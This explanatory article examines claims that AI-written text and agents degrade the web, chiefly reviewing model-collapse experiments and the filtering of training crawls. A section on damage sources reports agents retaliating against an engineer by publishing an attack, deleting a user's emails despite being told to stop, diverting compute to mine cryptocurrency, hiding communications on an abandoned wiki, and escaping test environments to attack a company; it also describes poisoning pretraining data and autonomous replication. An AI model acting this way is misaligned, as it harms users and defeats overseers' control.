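# Degradation of the public internet by AI-written text and autonomous agents

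## The claim and the terms it needs

AI developers train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on text collected mostly from public web pages. They and their customers also have these models search the internet, fill in forms, write code and post messages online. Everyone else depends on the same public internet for news, shopping, court filings and software.

Since at least 2018, writers have warned that AI could spoil this network. Some of them fear for the web as training data, others for the web as infrastructure. Taken together, the warnings amount to a broad claim: a growing number of AI agents, some of them outside anyone's control, could degrade both. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line. The claim is easier to examine as two chains of steps. The data chain runs as follows:

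1. Agents publish text on the open web.
2. Web crawls collect it. A web crawl is a collection of pages that a program gathers by following links.
3. The filters that developers apply to a crawl miss it.
4. Later models learn from it and get worse.

The infrastructure chain is shorter:

1. Agents send requests to websites, post content on them and break into systems.
2. They do this faster than the owners of the sites can respond.
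3. Services that people depend on fail, or their owners close them to the public.

Each chain depends on all of its steps, and evidence for one step is not evidence for the next. For example, large numbers of machine-written pages do not harm future models if developers can filter them out, and a steep rise in automated requests does not cause websites to close if they can absorb the traffic.

### From a web crawl to a training set

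*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025), a study of how many AI systems influence one another, describes the data chain as a feedback loop. If agents supply training data to each other, the quality of each agent, and so of the whole system, may deteriorate over time. The loop is stable when people correct the false statements that models produce and so maintain the quality of the web. It becomes unstable when crawlers download uncurated pages and new models train on them, so that errors build up. Researchers call the loss of accuracy and variety that occurs when each generation of models trains on the output of earlier ones model collapse. The study presents this deterioration as a risk but does not measure it. How closely the unstable loop resembles practice depends on what developers do with the crawled pages before training.

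That work produces the pretraining set, the text used in the first and largest stage of training, when a model learns to predict what comes next in a passage. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers do not usually share full details of their training text. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an openly documented family of models, is an exception. The developers started from 104 releases of Common Crawl, the largest public web crawl, and reduced them in stages.

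| Stage | Web documents left |
|---|---|
| Pages in the crawl, up to the end of 2024 | 252.6 billion |
| After rules against spam, adult sites, very short or long pages, excess symbols, repetition and text not in English | 38.8 billion |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After removal of passages that recur across pages | 9.7 billion |
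| In the final training mix | 3.15 billion |

The last reduction came from scoring and selecting pages. A small program sorted the pages into 24 topics and gave each one a quality score, which let the builders favour high-scoring pages and repeat some of them. To set the proportions, they trained many very small models on different mixtures and used their measured performance to calculate which mixture should work best. About one crawled document in eighty contributed to the final mix. Even so, Common Crawl supplied 76% of that mix, counted in tokens, the word fragments that models read. Another 14% was PDFs of academic papers, and 7% was computer code.

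Developers can also add licensed text and text made for training, such as worked problems or model-written explanations. Sadeddine and colleagues cite a licensing agreement between OpenAI and the publisher News Corp worth an estimated $250 million over five years. The *Olmo 3* team saved its question-and-answer material for a later, much smaller stage of training. Synthetic text, meaning text written by a model, is not a defect in itself when it is made for training, and *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) cites work in which synthetic reasoning data improved models' reasoning. The data chain concerns contamination, which is synthetic text that the builders of a training set did not intend to include and cannot reliably identify.

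Removing duplicates is a strong defence against programs that post the same thing many times, but it offers little protection against programs that write something new on every page. In *CuraWeb* (2026), another training set drawn from Common Crawl, removing exact copies alone cut the number of documents from 184.9 billion to 41.4 billion.

The remaining filters mostly check the form of a page. *DeGenTWeb* (2026), a study of websites that consist mainly of machine-written text, describes a widely used set of rules that rejects a page if, for example, its most common pair of words takes up more than a fifth of its characters. Such a rule catches crude spam, but fluent text passes whether or not a person wrote it and whether or not it is true. Quality scores don't solve this problem either. The scoring program for *Olmo 3* was trained to recognize good text partly on UltraChat and WildChat,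 two collections of chatbot conversations, so a high score is weak evidence that a person wrote the text.

The most direct test of the filtering step comes from *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which studied tools that opponents of AI use to try to disrupt crawlers. One of them, Poison Fountain, is a web service that generates text and code with deliberate errors. Three annotators checked 322 of its documents and found at least one defect, such as an invented fact or broken logic, in 68% of them. The researchers then ran the service's output through copies of four public filtering systems. The code passed 93.6% of the time, compared with 95.0% for ordinary code from GitHub. Between 0.1% and 50.8% of the prose passed, depending on the system.

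Even where the filters worked, they did not detect errors. A single rule, which requires most words to contain a letter, rejected most of the prose that was filtered out, and it rejected genuine technical documentation at a higher rate. There is also no obvious automatic replacement. When Zhang and colleagues gave six language models the annotators' instructions, the models' judgments agreed only weakly to moderately with the human ones.

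The study also found such material in real collections. Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from three sites that serve generated junk, and one page from an earlier crawl reached FineWeb, a public training set. These numbers are tiny compared with the billions of documents in the table above, and people put the material there on purpose. The result shows that filters can let bad text through, but it does not show how much AI-written text ordinarily gets into training sets or that any model became worse.

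A program can put text in a crawl by posting it on other people's websites. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes an attack in which automated accounts leave comments that crawlers collect along with the rest of the page. Deleting a comment later does not remove it from a crawl that has already stored it. Old crawls also preserve pages from before the spread of chatbots, which developers can still use, but an old crawl has no text about anything that happened after it was made.

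### "AI weeds" and the infrastructure chain

The worry about infrastructure predates ChatGPT. The World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2018* includes a scenario titled "A Tangled Web", in which low-level algorithms multiply until they choke the internet. Businesses would find it harder to deliver services, some governments might wall off parts of the network, and people could be crowded out. The Forum published the scenario as one of ten possible shocks and said they were not predictions.

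Joelle Jenny, a former diplomat who contributed the scenario, explained the mechanism in *AI weeds*, a World Economic Forum article from the same year. It begins with useful programs that tidy up computer systems or manage data in a supply chain. Their makers let them work across more and more tasks, hide so that antivirus software will not interfere, copy themselves to reach data held elsewhere, and finally rewrite parts of their own code. Programs that copy themselves with variations undergo a kind of evolution, and those best at finding memory and bandwidth spread furthest. This can happen without anyone intending harm. Jenny compared the outcome to weeds on an old building, which do more damage the longer they stay.

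The article contains no measurements and does not mention training data. Its weakest point is the claim that present software will "inevitably" develop into programs that have all of these abilities together. Developers have good reasons to grant some of them but obvious reasons to withhold others, above all the ability to hide. The scenario is still a useful reference because it distinguishes harm to a shared system from malice. It also describes the loss as a gradual erosion of something people take for granted, with no single failure to mark it.

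Jenny's weeds damage the internet by using up its capacity, and site owners' defences can damage it too. *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (2025), which broadly favours agents, warns that services may react to unchecked automation by feeding false data to automated visitors or by using harder CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to tell people from programs. Harder CAPTCHAs also shut out some people. False data can end up in a training set, as Zhang and colleagues found, so defending the infrastructure can make the data problem worse.

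Money also connects the chains, and this link doesn't depend on rogue agents. Stephanie Cohen, an executive at the internet company Cloudflare, argues in a World Economic Forum article that creators cannot survive if bots take their work at scale without payment, and that AI systems will degrade in turn once good original material disappears (Cohen, 2026). Cloudflare sells tools for controlling crawlers, so she has a commercial interest here. Sadeddine and colleagues similarly argue that if people put every question to a chatbot and stop visiting websites, publishers lose advertising income, Wikipedia loses donors, and the reason to publish weakens.

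### Crawlers, chatbots and agents

Press reports often use "bot" for several kinds of program that put different burdens on a website. A crawler, as Tech Policy Press explains, visits a site, downloads its content, follows the links and does the same on the pages it reaches. It can overload a server, but it normally only reads. A chatbot replies to a person's messages, and what it writes reaches the web only if somebody publishes it. An agent can act on the web itself, for instance by logging in, submitting a form, editing a page or running a program. It chooses each step based on the result of the last one.

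The border between chatbot and agent is not sharp. The economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues define agents as autonomous software that pursues goals for a person or organisation, called the principal. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) counts any language model with some autonomy and access to tools, which includes most consumer chatbots, since these can usually search the web. A count of "agents" or "agent incidents" can differ a great deal between the two definitions.

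The difference between crawlers and agents matters just as much when measuring traffic. Crawlers collecting training data still accounted for 67.5% of AI-driven traffic, according to figures from the cybersecurity firm HUMAN Security reported by Fortune (2026). Much of the load that site owners attribute to AI therefore comes from companies gathering text and would exist even without agents.

### Three sources of damage

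People who publish AI-written text are the first source, and the easiest to mistake for agents. Schmitz and colleagues collected 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions in which officials or reputable outside sources linked a surge in demand for a government service to the public's use of AI. In Germany, some social courts attributed much of a 55% rise in cases in 2025 to AI-generated claims. Although the paper's title includes the word "agentic", in almost all the cases a language model wrote the text and a person submitted it by hand. The researchers found no sign yet of agents using government websites on their own, and they state that their method cannot prove that AI caused the surges. Deliberate sabotage such as Poison Fountain also falls into this category, because people decide to put the material online.

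Agents that work for users do what they are asked, and any harm comes from the number of requests or from what was requested. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026), which argues for giving agents access to websites, concedes that they threaten sites that depend on advertising, because an agent may fetch a page without loading the advertisements. Nobody has misbehaved when this happens. An agent that breaks into a server because a criminal told it to is also working for its user, however serious the damage, and the criminal is the one to stop.

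A rogue agent acts against the intentions of its developer and operator, or without any human control. A March commentary in Fortune (2026) listed three incidents within three weeks: an agent published an attack on a software engineer who had rejected its code, another kept deleting the emails of a safety director at Meta after she told it to stop, and a third diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. The commentary called this a pattern, but the incidents are weak evidence of one on the public internet, because only the attack on the engineer involved publishing anything, and the deleted emails harmed the agent's own user. Later incidents in 2026 fit the claim better. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes agents that used an abandoned German wiki as a message board, and PBS reported on agents that left their test environments and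 attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

An agent that disobeys its operator still has one, who can usually cut off its computing power or its account after noticing the disobedience. Researchers use the term "autonomous replication" for an agent's ability to obtain its own computing power, run copies of itself there and avoid being shut down. An agent with that ability would be much closer to Jenny's weeds.

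The remedies differ accordingly. Rules for publishing AI text would not have stopped the agents on the wiki, and tighter control of test environments would not help a German court. Four questions therefore apply to every case. Was the harm to training data, a service, or only the agent's own user? How large was it relative to the thing harmed? Which kind of agent, if any, caused it? Could anyone undo the damage, as an editor can restore a vandalised page, or had it already spread into stored crawls, trained models or a site that has closed?

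## The 2024 Nature experiments on training models with their own output

The best-known evidence for the last step of the data chain, in which later models get worse by learning from machine-written text, comes from *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024). The researchers wanted to know what would happen to future versions of GPT, the model family behind ChatGPT, once language models had written much of the text online. They trained a small language model on text that its predecessor had written, and repeated this for nine generations. A first version of the work appeared in 2023 and introduced the name "model collapse".

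The researchers generated the synthetic text themselves and trained the next model on it directly, without using agents or collecting AI-written pages from the web. The experiments therefore test only the fourth step of the data chain and assume the first three.

### Nine generations of a small model

The researchers started with OPT-125m, a language model from Meta with 125 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Meta had already pretrained it on a large body of text. Shumailov and colleagues then fine-tuned it, which means that they trained it further on a narrower collection, in this case a set of Wikipedia articles called wikitext2. The result was generation 0. Each later generation came about in the same way:

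1. The researchers cut the original Wikipedia text into blocks of 64 tokens.
2. For every block, the current model wrote the 64 tokens that it predicted would come next.
3. These continuations formed a new dataset of the same size as the original.
4. The researchers fine-tuned the next model on the new dataset.

A model that made no errors would have reproduced wikitext2 exactly. Human text supplied the prompts throughout, even when none of it remained in the training data. The researchers ran each experiment five times with different random seeds.

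They measured the damage by perplexity, a standard score for how well a model predicts a text. As the model reads, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If p₁, p₂, … are the probabilities that it gave to the N tokens that did come next, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N).

On the Wikipedia text, OPT-125m scored 115 before fine-tuning and 34 after it; lower scores are better. A model that gave each correct token a probability of 1 in 34 would score 34.

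In the main experiment, each generation trained for five passes over data that included none of the original text. The article gives the loss as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which is ambiguous but most likely means that perplexity rose by that much, since a score of 20 or 28 would be better than the starting score of 34, and the charted scores lie roughly between 35 and 60. In the second experiment, every generation's training data included a random 10% of the original text. Scores stayed between about 32 and 42, which the researchers call minor degradation. However, this experiment also used ten passes over the data, so the original text may not account for the whole difference.

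The researchers then used the generation 0 model to measure how probable the later models' text was. The later models produced more and more text to which it assigned a high probability, but also a growing number of passages that it would almost never have generated.

In one printed example, the prompt was about who designed the towers of medieval English parish churches. Generation 0 stayed on architecture but described an 18th-century church that "dates from the late 19th century". Generation 1 placed one St. Peter's Basilica in Rome and another in Buenos Aires. Generation 5 listed 24 languages. Generation 9 wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. As the contradiction in generation 0 shows, such a small model wrote nonsense even before it had trained on synthetic text. Later generations also became repetitive and lost the subject altogether.

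Language models often repeat themselves, so repetition alone might have caused the decline. To test this, Shumailov and colleagues penalised repeated phrases while the models were writing. The models still collapsed, and perplexity was double that of the original experiment because the models avoided repeats by choosing worse continuations.

### Three sources of error

Shumailov and colleagues attribute the decline to three kinds of error that build up over successive generations. They consider the first, statistical approximation error, the most important. It arises because a finite sample may by chance leave out something rare. A larger sample reduces this error, and an infinite one would remove it.

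Functional expressivity error comes from limited model capacity. Suppose the data form two separate clusters and the model can only fit a single bell-shaped curve. The best curve may put much of its probability in the gap between the clusters, where there were few real examples. Even unlimited data would not correct this. If this were the only error, it would occur only in the first generation, because later models would be fitting data from a single bell-shaped curve, which they can match exactly.

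The third kind, functional approximation error, comes from imperfect learning. The training procedure may favour some solutions over others, or its objective may differ from what the developers want, so even a model with enough data and capacity can learn the wrong solution.

A more powerful model does not necessarily solve the problem, because it can more accurately reproduce both the original text's patterns and the random quirks of a particular sample.

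The article divides the decline into two stages. In early model collapse, the model loses information about the tails, which are the rare facts, words and styles in the data. In late model collapse, its output barely resembles the original data and is usually much less varied. Early collapse is harder to notice. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025), a master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, points out that average performance can look stable while rare patterns are disappearing.

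### How a rare fact disappears

A simple model that only counts things is enough to show early collapse. Suppose a fact has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the model generates 10,000 statements. The chance that none of them contains the fact is

(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.37.

A fact expected to appear once in a sample of a model's output is missing from the sample about 37% of the time. When it is missing, the next model, which estimates probabilities by counting the statements in the sample, gives the fact a probability of zero and never produces it. Every later model does the same unless new human text reintroduces the fact.

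Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, worked out how quickly this happens. If a word appears λ times in the original text, the chance that it has disappeared after k generations is about exp(−λg_k), where g₁ = 1 and g_k = 1 − exp(−g_(k−1)) for each later generation. The table applies this formula to words of different frequencies.

| Appearances in the original text | Missing after 1 generation | Missing after 10 generations | Missing after 100 generations |
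|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 84% | 98% |
| 10 | less than 0.01% | 18% | 82% |
| 100 | less than 0.01% | less than 0.01% | 14% |

Suresh and colleagues found that the time it takes to lose a word is roughly proportional to how often the word occurred at the start, so rare words can disappear almost immediately while fairly common ones last a long time. They also tested simple word-sequence models on the same Wikipedia collection, with a million tokens per generation, and the number of surviving words stayed close to their predictions.

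If the process goes on indefinitely, only one item is left. Shumailov and colleagues show that the chance of any given item being the one left equals its share of the original data. A fact that makes up 1 in 10,000 items therefore has a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming the model's only possible output.

Real language models differ from this example because a neural network gives some probability even to sequences that were not in its training data, so a lost fact could reappear by accident. But nothing in the training data would show that the fact was true, and the network could just as easily produce a similar-looking false statement. The strange passages in the later generations of OPT-125m are errors of this kind.

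### How variety shrinks

The second example shows late collapse using a Gaussian, the bell-shaped curve that describes, for instance, the heights of adults of one sex. Two numbers define the curve: the mean, which is its centre, and the variance, which measures its spread. Each round draws 100 values from the current curve, fits a new curve to them and discards the old one.

The usual method of fitting, maximum likelihood, picks the curve under which the sample would have been most probable. It sets the new variance to the average squared distance between the sampled values and their own mean. Because that mean is calculated from the same values, it lies closer to them than the true mean does, and the distances come out slightly too small. With n values, the expected new variance is (n − 1)/n times the old one. For n = 100 the factor is 0.99, and after 100 generations

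0.99^100 ≈ 0.37.

On average, about 37% of the original variance is left.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n when calculating the variance corrects this bias. The theorem in the Nature article uses the corrected estimate, and the variance still shrinks to zero with probability one. This happens because each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor. The factors average 1, but equal percentage gains and losses do not cancel when multiplied. For example, a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the original variance. Most chains of models therefore lose variety, while a few with very high variance keep the average from falling.

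An average can make the typical outcome look better than it is. In the maximum-likelihood example, chains keep an average of 37% of their variance after 100 generations, but the same formulas imply that a typical chain keeps only about 13%.

The second part of the theorem is that the expected distance between the fitted curve and the original grows without limit. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a critique of research on model collapse, attribute this growth to the mean, which moves a little at random in every generation, and not to the loss of the tails. Although the average over all possible chains grows without limit, Ott proves that the distance in any single chain almost surely settles at a finite value, because the steps become smaller as the variance shrinks.

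According to Suresh and colleagues, the number of generations needed for the variance to collapse grows roughly in proportion to the sample size. Collapse takes on a scale of hundreds of generations with a hundred samples, and millions of generations with a million samples. Ott adds that the variance need not vanish at all if the dataset grows clearly faster than in proportion to the number of generations. Proportional growth is too slow to prevent collapse.

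Both examples show why information disappears when models learn from samples of each other's output. They also suggest that sampling error alone would act slowly at the scale of a web crawl, except on the rarest material. OPT-125m declined within nine generations, so much of that decline probably came from the other two kinds of error, or from something in how the models generated text.

### What the design assumes

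Shumailov and colleagues describe each new dataset as a mixture of the newest model's output, the previous generation's data and the original human data. Their proofs set the last two shares to zero. (The article as first printed named the wrong share here, and *Author Correction* (2025) fixed only that symbol.) In the main language-model experiment, each generation likewise learns only from the previous generation's output, apart from what OPT-125m retained from its original pretraining. The 10% experiment relaxes this condition slightly.

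The researchers also did not filter the synthetic text. The filters developers use on web crawls would probably have caught some of the repetitive output of the late generations. The researchers did choose the model that performed best on human-written validation text as the base for later generations, and they note that the collapse could have been more pronounced otherwise.

The model was small even for its time, and the experiment covered only fine-tuning, whereas the data chain concerns pretraining. Shumailov and colleagues wrote that they could "easily replicate" the result with larger models trained from scratch, but decided against it because of the energy required. The article therefore has no direct evidence about pretraining. Size alone may not protect models from collapse, though. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) cites several earlier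 studies in which larger models made the collapse worse.

The choice of beam search also mattered. This method generates text by following several possible continuations at once, five in this case, and keeping the most probable. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, ran a similar experiment on the same Wikipedia collection with two other small models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2. They compared beam search with methods that pick each token at random according to its probability, which is closer to how chatbots usually write. The table gives perplexity at generation 0 and after nine generations of training on synthetic text.

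| How the model chose its tokens | GPT-2, start | GPT-2, after nine generations | SmolLM2, start | SmolLM2, after nine generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 29.3 | 78.1 | 13.4 | 88.9 |
| At random from all tokens | 29.3 | 58.6 | 13.4 | 14.8 |
| At random from the 50 most probable tokens | 29.3 | 48.4 | 13.4 | 19.0 |

SmolLM2's perplexity rose more than sixfold with beam search, but by about 10% when it sampled from all tokens. Drayson and colleagues called the collapse under beam search unrealistic and left the method out of their later tests. But GPT-2's perplexity doubled even with ordinary sampling, so beam search cannot explain all of the degradation. Perplexity can also miss part of the loss. With a setting that slightly favoured probable tokens, SmolLM2 reached a perplexity of only 23.7, but its score for varied wording fell by about 70%.

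### What later work kept and dropped

Later researchers have largely accepted the Nature paper's explanation of model collapse. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* uses the same three sources of error and follows the Nature design for its single-model experiments. Schaeffer and colleagues reject most of the alarming predictions, but they still regard the loss of rare events, the tails of the distribution, as a real threat that deserves more attention. Shumailov and colleagues had also stressed the importance of rare events, noting that they often concern marginalised groups.

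A model's output can also lose variety without retraining. Many chatbots now search the web before they answer, and in *RAG Collapse* (2026) Druck and Smith, who work at the marketing company Graphite, tested what happens when such a system finds articles based on its own earlier answers. They had language models answer a question from real web pages, turned the answers into articles, added the articles to the sources and asked again. In 79.6% of 1,528 simulations, the answers became essentially identical. One self-written source was sometimes enough to start this convergence, because the models cited their own text more often than other sources. Without self-written articles, the answers stayed varied. The simulations leave out the new human articles that would keep appearing on the real web, so the percentage is not a forecast.

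The meaning of "collapse" has become less clear. Schaeffer and colleagues examined 28 papers and found eight definitions, including any rise in error, error that grows without limit, shrinking variety and the loss of rare data. They cite the 2023 version of the Nature work as an example of a paper that shifts between definitions. By their reading, the perplexity of OPT-125m rose at first, then fell and levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above that of the first model. On a starting score of 34, this would be an increase of about 4 to 17 points, so the 20 to 28 points in the Nature article may describe the worst generations. A model whose error levels off has become worse, but it has not collapsed under the definition that requires error to grow without limit. The result does fit another definition, under which a model collapses when it starts to produce things that the original data would never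 contain.

The claim that model collapse is universal and inevitable has held up least well. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) is a mathematical study of networks of models that learn from one another. It finds that a model collapses if it receives data, directly or through other models, from an unstable source, but that a model can train entirely on synthetic text and remain sound if the model supplying the text has a stable source. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* reports that a simplified kind of neural network, trained repeatedly on generated data, can settle on a stable and well-organised dataset. These theoretical results rule out the simple argument that synthetic text must ruin any model that learns from it, but they do not show that the web is a stable source.

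Shumailov and colleagues recommended preserving human-written text and continuing to collect more of it. They expected a "first mover advantage" for companies that had gathered their data before AI-written text became common, and they called for developers to share information that would help identify such text. In their experiments, the damage was permanent only for the models trained on synthetic text. Anyone who still had the original Wikipedia articles could have trained a sound model on them.

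Critics most often attack the assumption that each generation of models discards the human text. Developers have little reason to discard it, since they can still use old crawls. Schaeffer and colleagues consider complete deletion unrealistic and conclude that standard practice can avoid several of the best-known collapse scenarios. Schaeffer had a stake in the question as a co-author of *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), which repeated the test while keeping the earlier text.

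## Experiments that keep the human text

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Matthias Gerstgrasser, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues compared two ways of training successive generations of models. Under replacement, as in the main Nature experiment, each generation trains only on the newest synthetic text. Under accumulation, each generation also trains on all the text that earlier generations used, including the original.

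### Replacement against accumulation

The researchers used four small models: a GPT-2 design with 9 million parameters, and three Llama 2 designs with 12, 42 and 125 million. They trained every generation from scratch, so the experiment covers pretraining, which the Nature article did not test. Each model generated a new dataset as large as the original, and the next model trained either on that dataset alone or on the original data plus every dataset generated so far.

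The original text was TinyStories, about 470 million tokens of stories at a kindergarten reading level. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories, so they are a stand-in for human text. This doesn't invalidate the comparison, which tests whether later models keep what the original text contained. But children's stories contain few rare facts, so the experiment is a weak test of whether models lose them.

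Test loss (the logarithm of perplexity) rose with each generation for every model under replacement, but stayed level or fell under accumulation. The 125-million-parameter model trained on accumulated text still wrote a coherent story about a crab and its shell in the third generation. Under replacement, a model of the same design wrote phrases such as "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant" by the eighth generation.

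Accumulation also gives later models more text, which might explain its advantage. To check this, the researchers ran a version of replacement in which the synthetic dataset grew as fast as the accumulated one. The models still got worse, though more slowly, so the advantage did not come from quantity alone.

Accumulation worked less well for images. When the team trained a series of models on photographs of faces, the error still rose under accumulation, though much more slowly than under replacement. Later models still varied major features such as gender but no longer seemed to produce glasses and accessories, a loss of the tails even though accumulation avoids the worst of model collapse.

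### Why the error stays bounded

Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the difference with linear regression, which predicts an output as a weighted sum of d inputs. The true weights are w\*, and each observed output includes random noise with variance σ². The first model estimates the weights from T real examples. It then relabels the same inputs with its own predictions plus fresh noise, and the next model learns from those labels.

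Let w_n be the weights that the nth model learns, and e_n the error that the noise in the nth batch would cause on its own. Under replacement, each model copies the last one and adds a new error:

w_n = w_(n−1) + e_n.

The errors are independent, so their variances add up, and the nth model's expected squared error is n times that of the first.

Under accumulation, fitting n equal batches together gives the average of the fits to each batch. The first n − 1 batches have the average w_(n−1), and the new batch alone would give w_(n−1) + e_n. Therefore

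w_n = [(n − 1)w_(n−1) + w_(n−1) + e_n] / n = w_(n−1) + e_n/n.

The new batch is only 1/n of the data, so only 1/n of its error gets through. Squaring turns this into 1/n², and the expected squared error becomes

σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²).

The factor in front is the first model's error. The sum in brackets never passes a fixed limit, because for every i from 2 upwards

1/i² < 1/(i(i − 1)) = 1/(i − 1) − 1/i.

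Adding the right-hand sides from 2 to n cancels everything except 1 − 1/n, so the whole sum stays below 2. Its exact limit is π²/6, or about 1.645.

In the growing-replacement control, generation i adds 1/i to the error instead of 1/i², and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows slowly but without limit. The table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's.

| Generation | Replacement | Replacement with growing synthetic data | Accumulation |
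|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |
| Limit | none | none | 1.645 |

The bound holds even though the original examples shrink to 1% of the data by generation 100 and nobody adds new human data. In the second respect, the set-up is more pessimistic than the real web.

It is more optimistic in another respect, because it assumes that errors are random and average out to zero. If every model instead errs in the same direction by the same amount b, the derivation adds b/n in each generation, and the total grows without limit even under accumulation. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) gives a related example in which each model learns only from the one before, and each fit has a small bias that shrinks as the sample grows. To keep the total error small, sample sizes must grow faster than the square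 of the generation number, whereas for purely random errors anything clearly faster than linear growth is enough.

Language models make systematic errors, because common sampling settings favour probable words over rare ones. The TinyStories models deteriorated faster with such a setting.

*When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) gives a more general proof for maximum likelihood, the fitting method in the earlier bell-curve example. Under standard assumptions, accumulating data avoids collapse even as the real share of the data approaches zero, and the sample size needs to grow only very slowly with the number of generations. The paper also gives counterexamples that violate those assumptions, in which models collapse arbitrarily quickly even though the same method would find the right answer from enough real data. These counterexamples are artificial, but they show that keeping old data is not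 always enough to prevent collapse.

### How a small synthetic share can stop progress

A much gloomier result came out six months after the accumulation paper. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, concluded that as little as 1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. They also studied linear regression, but they mixed real examples with examples from a second source whose weights differ from the true ones. When there are many examples for each input number, the test error is approximately

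σ²d/n + p²c²,

where n is now the total number of examples, p is the synthetic share, and c² measures how wrong the synthetic source is. More data reduces the first term towards zero but leaves the second unchanged. The error therefore levels off unless p itself approaches zero.

When σ² = 1 and c² = 1, a value of c² that the researchers class as very low quality, 1% synthetic data puts the floor at 0.0001. The ordinary error falls to that level only at 10,000 examples per input number. With 10% synthetic data the floor is 0.01, which the ordinary error reaches at 100 examples per input number. "Collapse" here means that more data no longer helps, so a model at the floor could still be very good.

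The proof also applies to more than AI-written text, because Dohmatob and colleagues define synthetic data as any training data that deviates from the distribution they test the model on. Careless human writing would count as synthetic, and machine-written text that matched the real distribution perfectly would do no harm.

Their language experiment gives weaker support than the theory does. They trained GPT-2 models on BabiStories, another collection of machine-written children's stories, and replaced part of it with stories generated by their own model. Moderate amounts of this synthetic text slowed the improvement from additional data. The researchers expected progress eventually to plateau or become very slow. They had not yet observed a plateau for language, but they had observed one in a test with images of handwritten digits.

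The two papers do not contradict each other, partly because they address different questions. Gerstgrasser and colleagues examine whether the error stays bounded over many generations, while Dohmatob and colleagues examine whether it keeps falling as the dataset grows in a single round of training. When data accumulates, the error stays bounded but does not keep falling. In the table above, the hundredth model has 100 times as much data as the first, but its error is about 63% higher.

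The accumulation proof and *Strong Model Collapse* also assume different kinds of flaws in the synthetic data. In the proof, synthetic examples are wrong only because earlier models learned from limited, noisy samples, so making every batch ten times larger cuts the error roughly tenfold. In *Strong Model Collapse*, the flaw is measured by c², which stays the same however much data there is.

Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, show what happens between these assumptions. They studied a simple language model that estimates the probability of each next word by counting. Each generation trains on a mixture of fresh human text and text from the latest model, without knowing which is which. If R_t is the expected error in generation t, n_t the sample size and a_t the share of fresh human text, then

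R_t = (n₀/n_t)R₀ + (1 − 1/n_t)(1 − a_t)²R_(t−1).

This expression nearly matches the formula from *Strong Model Collapse*. The first term is sampling error, and the second is the synthetic share squared, times the error of the synthetic source. Here, though, the synthetic source is the previous model, which can improve.

The outcome depends on two quantities:

- If the sample size and the human share both stay constant, the error settles above the first model's. In a large sample it ends up about 1.33 times as high with 50% fresh human text, 5.3 times with 10%, and 50 times with 1%.
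- If the human share stays constant and the sample size keeps growing, the error falls to zero, whatever the share.
- If the human share declines towards zero, the error can still vanish, provided that the share declines slowly enough and the samples grow fast enough. A share of 1/t with a sample size proportional to t² is sufficient.

Bakshi and Chakraborty found that reusing old data cannot make later models better than the first, which matches the accumulation results. An archive of old crawls can protect models against decline, but improving them requires fresh text with new information from outside the loop. They also assume that synthetic text is a fair sample of what the latest model would write, but spam optimised for search engines probably is not.

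### Eight meanings of "collapse"

Some of the dispute is about what counts as collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues describe two teams that interpreted the same chart differently. It showed an image generator's error doubling by the fifth generation and then levelling off. The team that ran the experiment called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the levelling off as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse.

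*A Tale of Tails* (2024) treats collapse as a change in scaling laws, the formulas that predict how much a model improves with more data or computing power. A model can collapse in this sense while still improving.

Schaeffer and colleagues decided which definitions matter by giving more weight to studies that came close to what they consider realistic conditions for pretraining. Under these conditions, computing power, the amount of data and its quality all increase, synthetic text accumulates alongside human text, and the human share declines. The table gives their forecast for each of the eight definitions.

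| Definition of collapse | Forecast under realistic conditions |
|---|---|
| Average error rises catastrophically | Will not happen |
| Average error rises at all, compared with training on real data only | No separate forecast |
| Average error grows without limit | Will not happen |
| Variety shrinks towards nothing | No present threat, though partial loss of variety is a real problem |
| Scaling laws change | Possible, details unknown |
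| Whole categories disappear or blur together | Will happen, extent unclear |
| Rare data disappear | Will happen, extent unclear |
| Models produce things that the real data would never contain | No separate forecast |

The optimistic entries rest mainly on results about average error. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, nobody had yet worked out how accumulation affects the other kinds of collapse, including the loss of rare data, which a low average error can hide.

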